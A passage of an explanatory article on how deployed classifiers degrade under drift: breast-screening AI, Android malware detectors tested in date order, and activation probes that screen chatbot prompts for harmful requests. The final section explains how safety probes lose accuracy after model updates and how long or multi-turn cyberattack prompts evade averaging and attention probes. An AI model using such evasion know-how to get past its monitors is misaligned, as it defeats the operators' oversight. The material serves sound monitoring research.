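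GEMINI also doesn't show how Mia would perform after another upgrade, because the service paused changes to its X-ray machines during the study. The machines already ran version 1.10 of the software, while Mia's thresholds had been set using the earlier images. The supplier had recommended recalibration, but time and governance constraints prevented it. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. De Vries and colleagues say the difference could be due to natural variation or the newer software.

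A seven-month pause is manageable at one service but would be much harder to sustain in a larger project. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a study meant to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. Some of those sites will probably have to upgrade their machines before the study ends, and a full count of interval cancers won't be available until three years after the last woman is screened.

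## Android malware detectors tested in date order

Malware developers often change their software to evade classifiers, whereas patients and X-ray machines don't change for that reason. An Android malware detector classifies apps as malicious or harmless. Most detectors in research use static features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls, which a program can read from the app's files without running it. Public archives hold millions of dated apps, so researchers can train a detector on one year's apps and test it on those of later years. All the results below come from benchmark studies of this kind, not from products in live use.

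### Why malware detection drifts

Malicious apps fall into families, whose members share code or behaviour, and the mix of families keeps changing. *TIF* (2025) charts the monthly shares of ten large families. Even Airpush, which appeared in both the training and test periods, changed as its share fluctuated and Android's programming interface developed.

Malware authors also adapt. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) traced most of one detector's decline to about 100 features. Some features typical of harmless apps had become more common in malware, and some typical of malware had become rarer. The detector scores an app by adding up the weights of its features, so both changes lower a malicious app's score.

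Harmless apps also change over time. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared each year's malware with malware from 2013, and each year's harmless apps with harmless apps from 2013. The features that describe which functions call which changed the most, and they changed more in harmless apps than in malware.

### Rules for a fair test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much the design of a test can hide. They took 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 from the research archive AndroZoo. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, had flagged it, and as harmless if none had. By this rule, 12,735 were malicious.

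The researchers trained three detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. Drebin adds up weights for static features, and MaMaDroid uses a random forest to analyse patterns of calls between functions. The third is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

They set three rules for such tests:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must date from the same time. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones.
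- The share of malware in the test must be realistic. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers chose 10%.

To summarise a detector's performance over N months, they proposed the "area under time":

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(xₖ) is the score in month k, such as F1, which combines precision and recall. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A constant score of 0.7 gives the same AUT, so AUT can also hide a decline. Over 24 months the neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and Drebin 0.58, but Drebin did better for the first few months.

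### How a random split uses the future

Many earlier studies had used ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the apps, trains on nine tenths of them, tests on the rest, and repeats until every app has been tested. Suppose a new malware family appears in March 2016 and produces 100 similar apps. Shuffling puts about 90 of them in the training data, so the detector only has to recognise about ten near-copies, whereas a detector trained in 2014 would have seen none of them.

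Pendlebury and colleagues measured the difference with 10% malware in both training and testing.

| F1 score | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Date order | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A developer who relied on the random split would expect Drebin to score 0.91 after launch. That score is misleading from the first day, and repeating the random split on a larger archive would not correct it.

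Overall accuracy would not have given much warning either. Tested in date order on roughly 72,000 apps, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. It was about 93% accurate, although it missed more than half of the malware. MaMaDroid missed 5,689 malicious apps, nearly four fifths of the malware, and was still about 92% accurate.

In the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024), Kan, McFadden and colleagues repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, using Drebin and a neural network. They report that removing the biases can reduce measured performance by up to 50%.

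### How the share of malware changes precision

Even a test in date order can make a detector look better than it is if malware makes up too large a share of the apps. In a constructed example, a detector catches 600 of 1,000 malicious apps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The tester keeps the same malicious apps and varies the number of harmless ones.

| Share of malware | Harmless apps | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
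|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 180 | 77% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 20 | 97% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 111 | 2 | over 99% | 0.75 |

Changing the mix in this way is a base-rate shift, so precision rises while recall stays at 60%.

The effect is larger if the training data also contain mostly malware, because the detector then flags apps more readily. With 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.94 in date order and MaMaDroid 0.96, about the same as the 0.95 that a program would get by flagging every app. The paper that introduced MaMaDroid reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 with 86% malware.

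### Accuracy by year

Drebin and MaMaDroid are now mainly of historical interest, and larger archives cover a longer period. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which the archive had no usable entries. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping the last month of each year for testing. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

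| | Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 49% | 36% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Precision | 97% | 90% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 86% | 84% |
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |

Recall fell sharply while false alarms became rarer, so users would have had fewer reasons to complain even as the detector got worse. At these rates, in a stream with 10% malware, the share of apps flagged would fall from about 12% to 5%, which an operator might interpret as a decline in malware.

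Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. Kamol and colleagues found that the structure of harmless apps changed more than that of malware, which makes this explanation doubtful. But false alarms could still stay rare, because harmless apps can change a great deal without starting to resemble malware.

The decline was quieter in an older collection, API Graph, on which Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM with apps from 2012. Between 2013 and the years 2015 to 2018, recall fell from 73% to 57%. Accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, and AUC from 0.989 to 0.961. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures with the same pattern.)

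F1 on LAMDA declined unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering from 2019 to 2022, and dropping again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute the drops to drift, but the last one coincides with a large change in the class ratio. They aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but found only 794 malicious ones for 2024 and 23 for 2025.

The effect is easy to calculate for a detector that always catches 36% of malware and wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless apps. With the numbers of apps collected for 2022 and 2024, its results would be:

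| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps | 41,648 | 794 |
| Harmless apps | 44,768 | 47,633 |
| Precision | 96% | 32% |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 98% |

The detector had not changed, but it would look much worse by F1 and much better by accuracy. Recall and the false-alarm rate are therefore safer for comparing years, although a recall based on 23 apps is too noisy to mean much.

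LAMDA also breaks the first TESSERACT rule, because its list of possible features comes from apps of all years. This probably makes old detectors look slightly better than they would have been, so it can't explain the fall in recall.

### Accuracy by family

Ideally, an operator would know which malware families a detector misses. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Theo Chow and colleagues that identified the families that contributed most to drift and their effect on accuracy.

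LAMDA covers 1,380 malware families, but Haque and colleagues report only how much each family's features changed, not how accurately the detectors caught it. Only ten families appeared every year from 2013 to 2024. Six of them, including Airpush, changed little from year to year. Three others (umpay, fakeapp and dnotua) fluctuated strongly, especially around 2017 and 2018, soon after the first sharp fall in F1. The timing suggests a connection, but establishing it would require recall figures for each family.

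New malware families keep appearing. Of the 635 that Haque and colleagues identified in 2019, 259 had not appeared in earlier years. A larger difficulty is that many malicious apps can't be grouped with others by family. These "singletons" made up 3% of malicious apps in 2013 and 84% in 2021. The paper describes them in one place as the only members of their families and in another as apps without a family label. If the second description is right, the increase may reflect how antivirus companies name malware more than how diverse it is. Under either description, a table of recall by family would leave out most of the malware from 2021.

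### Whether newer detectors still decay

Kamol and colleagues tested whether richer information prevents the decline. They combined static features of 858,859 apps with records of each app's behaviour when run and the structure of its function calls. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years. With static features alone, LightGBM's F1 score fell from 92% in 2014 to an average of 36% for 2018 to 2025. The best combination of all three kinds of information reached only 48% in the later period.

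Kamol and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the three kinds of information and measured how closely the classifiers agreed, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. Without labels, an operator could have seen this warning as it developed, but would have needed labels to find out which classifier was wrong.

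Two papers from 2026 propose systems of cooperating AI agents that examine each app instead of relying on a detector trained on old examples. *Moirae* (2026) reports accuracy between about 87% and 92% for every year from 2017 to 2021. In the same test, the accuracy of CL-Malware, an existing detector that updates itself with selected new labels, fell from 92% to 62%. But Moirae's recall had dropped to about 77% by 2021, while its accuracy was still 91%. The paper attributes the drop to some malicious behaviour never occurring during the test run.

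*MARD* (2026) calls its system "profoundly immune to temporal aging", a strong claim for a test that ends in 2021. Its agents probably use a general-purpose language model trained on more recent text, so the model may already have learned about malware from the test period. This would break the rule that training data must be older than test data. MARD's figure for CL-Malware in 2021 is 71%, ten points higher than Moirae's, so a single detector's results also depend heavily on the sample and setup.

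### Setting doubtful apps aside

A detector can also decline to decide. Transcend, which Roberto Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks how well a new app fits the class that the detector has assigned to it. It first measures how unusual the app is for that class, then calculates

p = (known apps in the class that are at least as unusual) / (all known apps in the class)

If the detector calls an app harmless and only 10 of 1,000 known harmless apps are at least as unusual, p is 1%. When p falls below a threshold for the class, the system quarantines the app until an analyst can examine it. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) developed the theory and a revised version, Transcendent, in *Transcending Transcend*. They report that Transcendent outperformed earlier approaches on five years of malware data, after they had removed sources of bias from the original evaluation.

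Rejection decisions require no labels, but somebody has to examine the quarantined apps. Rejection can also miss silent drift, because a malicious app that closely resembles ordinary harmless ones gets a high p-value, so the system accepts the detector's mistake.

### Retraining on selected apps

Labelling every new app would be too expensive, so active learning selects the apps whose labels are likely to improve the detector most. The simplest method selects the apps with the least certain classifications, which for a linear detector are those closest to the threshold. Analysts label these apps, and the operator retrains the detector each month.

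Pendlebury and colleagues compared the drawbacks of this method and a rejection rule based on the probabilities of incorrect predictions. Each score is the area under time (AUT) for F1 over 24 months.

| | Apps labelled | Apps quarantined (Drebin / MaMaDroid) | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Label 1% each month | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
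| Label 10% each month | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

One cited estimate is that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, the 709 labels would take nine days of work spread over two years, and examining the apps Drebin quarantined would take about 129 days. Labelling every app would take 900 days, which is longer than two years, and would give hardly better results than labelling a tenth of them. Rejection made MaMaDroid's score slightly worse.

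Removing harmless apps from MaMaDroid's training data until half of the remaining apps were malicious also helped, and this required no new labels. The detector's score without updates rose from 0.32 to 0.53. It missed 3,000 fewer malicious apps but raised 4,160 false alarms, up from 274.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) developed a more elaborate version of active learning in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. Their system learns a representation that takes account of malware families, then uses it to classify apps and choose uncertain ones for labelling. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes how each month's selected apps are added to the training data and the updated classifier is tested on the next month's apps.

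Kamol and colleagues tested this method with 400 labels a month, about five days' work at the same rate. With static features, its F1 score was 96% in 2014, 87% in 2016 and 2017, and 71% from 2018 to 2025. The last score is about twice that of the best static detector without updates, but performance still declined despite the monthly labels. CADE, another method for adapting to drift, fell to 21%.

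The 400 labels don't replace a random audit of unflagged apps, because they are unlikely to cover malware that the detector confidently classifies as harmless.

### When the labels themselves change

All these studies treat antivirus verdicts as the truth, but the verdicts change. *Maat* (2020) compared VirusTotal's reports on the same apps at two dates and found that almost 85% had at least one changed verdict. Most of these changes are too small to alter a label based on four engines. Verdicts can also change without affecting the number of engines that flag an app. In *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), that number stayed the same for one app over six weeks of 2019 because one engine had started to flag it and another had stopped.

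Haque and colleagues checked how antivirus verdicts on LAMDA's malware had changed since AndroZoo recorded them. No engine still flagged 2,985 of the 369,906 malicious apps, or 0.8%. The share was highest for 2017, at 5.2%, the year F1 first dropped sharply. Faulty labels could explain only a little of that drop. If a detector seemed to catch 40% of that year's malware and had missed every app that no engine now flags, removing those apps would raise its recall to only 42%. The uncertainty may be greater, because almost a quarter of the year's malicious apps had lost more than half of their positive verdicts.

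In another test, Haque and colleagues varied how many engines had flagged the malware, from 4 to 13. The detectors got worse over time in every version, which is good evidence that borderline labels did not cause the decline.

Delayed labels are harder to correct. According to *Marked for Disruption* (2021), VirusTotal can take months or years to flag a malicious file. Earlier research found that verdicts settle after about a year, which is partly why Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016. Haque and colleagues did not wait that long before labelling their latest apps, so some they counted as harmless may turn out to be malicious.

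The labelling rule also removes the hardest cases. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that one to three engines had flagged, about 13% of the archive, and the later benchmarks used the same rule. A detector in use has to classify these apps too, and they probably include new malware that most engines don't yet recognise. If every engine misses a malware family, the benchmark labels its apps harmless and scores a detector as correct when it misses them too.

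### From benchmarks to live products

A commercial product may decline more slowly than the detectors in these studies because it can combine several methods and receive frequent updates. Symantec, for example, uses static analysis and also observes programs as they run, according to *Marked for Disruption*. The benchmarks can't show how much this helps.

The industry figures these studies cite measure different things. Pendlebury and colleagues used a company's private estimate and a Google security report to work out how common Android malware is. Haque and colleagues cite reports of more than 33 million attacks blocked in 2024. A count of blocked attacks leaves out those the products missed, so it can rise while recall falls.

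## Text classifiers that guard language models

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to screen users' messages for toxic or dangerous requests, because a language model trained to refuse such requests still answers some of them. Some of these classifiers take only the text as input. Others use numbers that the language model computes while it processes the text, so updating the model also changes the classifier's inputs, much as new X-ray software changed the breast-screening system's images.

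### Reading a model's internal representations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. The simplest kind takes one list h, perhaps the one for the last token, and calculates

score = w·h + b

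where w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢᶜᵒʳᵉ), that the text is harmful. The language model computes h anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the running cost.

The probe's weights fit the numbers produced by one version of the model. In a constructed example with two numbers, the weights are (2, −1) and b is zero. A dangerous request represented as (3, 1) scores 5, and the probe flags it. If an updated model represents the same request as (1, 3), the score is −1 and the probe lets it through. The probe's input has changed while the request and its correct label have stayed the same, so for the probe this is an input-mix shift. With different weights, the new numbers may separate harmful from harmless requests just as well.

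### A simulated collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes. They used two models from the Qwen family to convert 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic according to crowdworkers' ratings, into lists of numbers. They scaled each list to length 1, trained a logistic regression classifier on 7,000 comments and kept 2,000 for testing. Rather than update either model, they altered the test lists artificially, rescaled them to length 1 and applied the unchanged classifier.

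The AUC started at 85% to 90%. The main alteration added a random number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The AUC fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, but at a σ of 0.028 it was 49.75%, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8, and that predictions made with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time.

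Confidence stayed high for the same reason as in the earlier example of two overlapping classes: the noise pushed some scores away from the threshold and others towards it. Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that such failures would escape standard monitoring seems too strong. Confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.25, and the difference in mean confidence between two samples of 2,000 has a standard error of at most 0.008. A fall of 0.12 is at least 15 times as large. An operator who compared mean confidence with its value at launch would clearly see the drop, but couldn't tell from it that the classifier had become useless.

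The study also compared how well the two models separated toxic from harmless comments.

| | Qwen 0.6B, base | Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.245 | 0.198 |
| Fisher ratio | 4.23 | 3.12 |
| Comments nearer the wrong class centre | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Relative loss of AUC at maximum drift | 39.2% | 41.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic text harder to separate from non-toxic text. But the tuned model also has almost seven times as many parameters as the base model, so the comparison can't show whether tuning or size mattered.

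### Checking the simulation

The following checks are not in the paper, but they use its published formulas. Sahoo and colleagues equate a σ of 0.02 with a turn of about 1 degree. But independent noise of that size in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the original vector, which has length 1, so the turn is about arctan 0.6, or 31 degrees. The 1-degree figure would be right if 0.02 were the length of the whole change.

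The researchers also tried adding the same vector of length σ to every comment's list and, separately, mixing each list with a rotated version of itself. The three kinds of change differ greatly in size at the same σ.

| σ | Random noise | Same shift for every comment | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

Noise that turns a vector by 31 degrees could plausibly ruin a classifier. A vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates has a typical coordinate of about 0.033, so noise of 0.02 per coordinate is at least 60% as large as the usual differences between comments.

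The result for the fixed shift is harder to believe. If v is the direction of the shift, each score becomes

w·(h + σv) + b = (w·h + b) + σ(w·v)

The last term is the same for every comment, so it changes neither the order of the scores nor the AUC. Rescaling the lists to length 1 affects them only slightly, because even at a σ of 0.15 the lengths differ by about half a percent. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three alterations reduced the AUC to between 46% and 52%. An error in the code, or a difference between the code and the published formulas, would explain this.

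The paper's theoretical explanation doesn't predict a collapse either. It assumes scores of about 1 in magnitude and noise with a variance of 896 × 0.02², or about 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6. Noise of that size would push a score across the threshold less than 5% of the time. However, the formula omits the classifier's rescaling of each coordinate, which could amplify the noise.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. Sahoo and colleagues write that 38.4% of all comments received wrong predictions with high confidence. With 48.3% of predictions wrong, that would be 79.5% of the errors, not the reported 72%. They also write that the 4B model's lists have a length of 1,024, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports lengths from 2,048 to 4,096 for a group of models that includes a Qwen model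 of the same generation and size.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real drift as an open question. Their experiment shows that a classifier can fail while remaining fairly confident, but it doesn't show how often model updates cause this.

### What real model updates do

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested two real successors of each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat version. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means training the base model on text written by a stronger one. Tsatsos trained the probes to recognise harmful requests, using 450 prompts that included harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?",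 and then applied them unchanged to the successors.

Distillation rotated the prompts' representations by about 16 to 38 degrees, judging by the reported similarities between old and new. The random noise that ruined the classifier in the simulation rotated them about as much. Yet the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across both kinds of successor and two sets of test prompts. Unlike random noise, which moves each text in its own direction, an update presumably moves similar texts in similar ways. Part of the movement may also be in directions that don't affect the probe's output, as in Badea and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays.

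The results are also evidence against the idea that instruction tuning makes classes harder to separate. In all four families, a probe trained on the chat model had an AUC 0.016 to 0.052 higher than one trained on the base model of the same size and design. However, the task was to recognise harmful requests, not toxic comments.

Keeping the old threshold was less safe. With the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A developer who checked only the AUC before releasing the new model would have missed this increase.

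*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage in a larger set of tests. The study used two instruction-tuned models, probes for four tasks, six layers and twelve updates. Some updates were quantizations, which store the model's weights with less precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

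| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Probes left with AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage depended heavily on the task. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests of probes for personal information, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. AUC also understated the practical loss. For probes that recognised harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 points. For those that recognised high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by 0.014 and recall by almost 12 points.

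Several differences could explain why Tsatsos found less damage. Tsatsos selected a good layer for each probe and studied one task, while Duan also counted weaker layers and tasks that were more fragile. Token position may also matter. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos's averaged the last eight. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship lost little accuracy between model versions when they read tokens within the text. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the updated version often performed worse than those trained and tested on the base version.

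In Duan's tests, the information that the probes needed usually survived the update. Retraining a probe on the new model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new representations back to the old ones, and put the original probe after the map. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUC or ended above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. None of the cases required recalibrating the scores, but a criterion based on AUC can't show whether recalibration is needed.

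Bakker and Louizos describe probes trained on each text's angles to several hundred reference examples, rather than on one model's coordinates. Any model can process the reference examples, so a probe trained on one model can work on another without new labels. On one safety data set, the AUC was 94.9% on the original model and 86.4% on others. On a second, it was 87.5% and 83.6%. These probes also held up better than ordinary ones after model updates, though transfer sometimes failed even when the new model still contained the relevant information.

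The effects of a model update are easier to check than those of most changes described so far. The developer chooses when to update, and the labels on stored prompts remain correct because the text hasn't changed. Running these labelled prompts through the new model before release would reveal a loss of AUC or a misplaced threshold. Sahoo and colleagues' advice to retrain after every update is safe but probably stricter than necessary, especially for quantization.

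### Probes that learned from short prompts

Users can also change a probe's inputs by writing different kinds of prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's representations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google now runs in live versions of Gemini, but the error rates below come from test sets.

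The researchers trained most of the probes without long prompts, because a prompt can contain a million tokens and the activations for a whole training set of such prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. They also chose the thresholds using only short prompts, so a failure on long ones could not have affected the choice.

The test set included long attacks, which hid a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or near the end of a large amount of code, and multi-turn attacks, which began innocently and became malicious over several messages. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify the prompts itself. The first probe averages its scores over all tokens, and the other two are explained below.

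| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, about cybersecurity | 11% | 10% | 7% | 14% |
| Multi-turn, about cybersecurity | 8% | 3% | 11% | 20% |
| Long, ordinary | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
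| Multi-turn | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Long | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |

The attention probe missed a tenth of the attacks in short prompts but seven eighths of those in long ones, so its performance would have looked acceptable in a test on short prompts alone. No probe was best for every type of input. Some of the test sets are also small. The published rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contains only 61 conversations, and the difference between 3% and 11% is five conversations.

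### Averages, maxima and windows

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a few harmful tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight in the average, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh them.

In a hypothetical example, a prompt contains 20 suspicious tokens, each with 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Together they weigh as much as 60,000 ordinary tokens. Their share of the total weight is 98% in a 1,000-token prompt but about 6% in a 900,000-token prompt, where the attack is nearly undetectable.

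Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids this dilution. Kramár and colleagues call this design MultiMax, and a probe they trained and ran this way missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score high by accident. If one token in a million does so, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a larger version flagged 82%.

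The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. This compromise prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting a harmful passage and usually prevents a single stray token from triggering a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments.

An automated search produced a similar result. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, tried about 2,500 designs. Its final probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of ordinary long prompts. The search used some long prompts to score the designs, but the probe itself was trained without them. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, but training it cost 22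 times as much.

### What one weighted error figure conceals

Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates on all the prompt types. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts by far the largest weight, because real attacks are rare and a classifier that often interrupts ordinary users is useless. In an earlier version of the ranking, an attention probe tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model used as a classifier.

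| | Attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| Long attacks missed | 92% | 13% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 60% | 21% |
| Harmless multi-turn cybersecurity prompts flagged | 0% | 13% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity prompts flagged | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.00% | 0.25% |

A developer choosing between the two classifiers by weighted error would have had no reason to prefer either. But someone who learned to hide requests in long prompts would almost always have got past the first and rarely past the second.

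The stated weights in this version were 1 for each type of attack, 2 for each type of harmless cybersecurity prompt and 50 for each type of ordinary prompt, but the published totals fit an attack weight of 0.4. With that weight, missing every long attack instead of catching them all would raise a classifier's weighted error by less than flagging one more in every 100 ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues later raised the stated attack weight to 5, partly because the earlier choice had produced very high miss rates, but the final totals fit a weight of 2.

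A shift towards long attacks would be even harder to see in the flag rate. In a constructed example, one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A probe catches 90% of short attacks and 12% of long ones, and flags 0.3% of harmless prompts. If long attacks grow from 2% to 20% of all attacks, recall falls from 88% to 74%. The flag rate falls from 0.3088% to 0.3074%, which no operator would notice.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model

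Screening every prompt with a second language model as capable as the first could double the running cost. A cascade uses the second model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. The system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to the second model for a decision.

Kramár and colleagues combined the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade that sends only some prompts to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash at the lowest-error setting, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

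The share of prompts that fall between the two thresholds is a form of margin density, so an operator could monitor it without labels, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes far from the thresholds. If a probe gives a long attack a very low score, the cascade accepts the prompt without passing it to the larger model. A cascade therefore corrects only the mistakes that score between the thresholds, and it misses the probe's confident mistakes, which were the majority of errors in Sahoo and colleagues' simulation.

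An operator could also send the larger model a random sample of the prompts that the probe accepts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 would contain at most about one attack, and Flash would mistakenly flag about 30 harmless prompts at its error rate for short prompts. A more practical check is to regularly run a labelled set of attacks, covering every known length and format, through the whole system. The random sample is still useful because the labelled set can't include formats that nobody has thought of yet.
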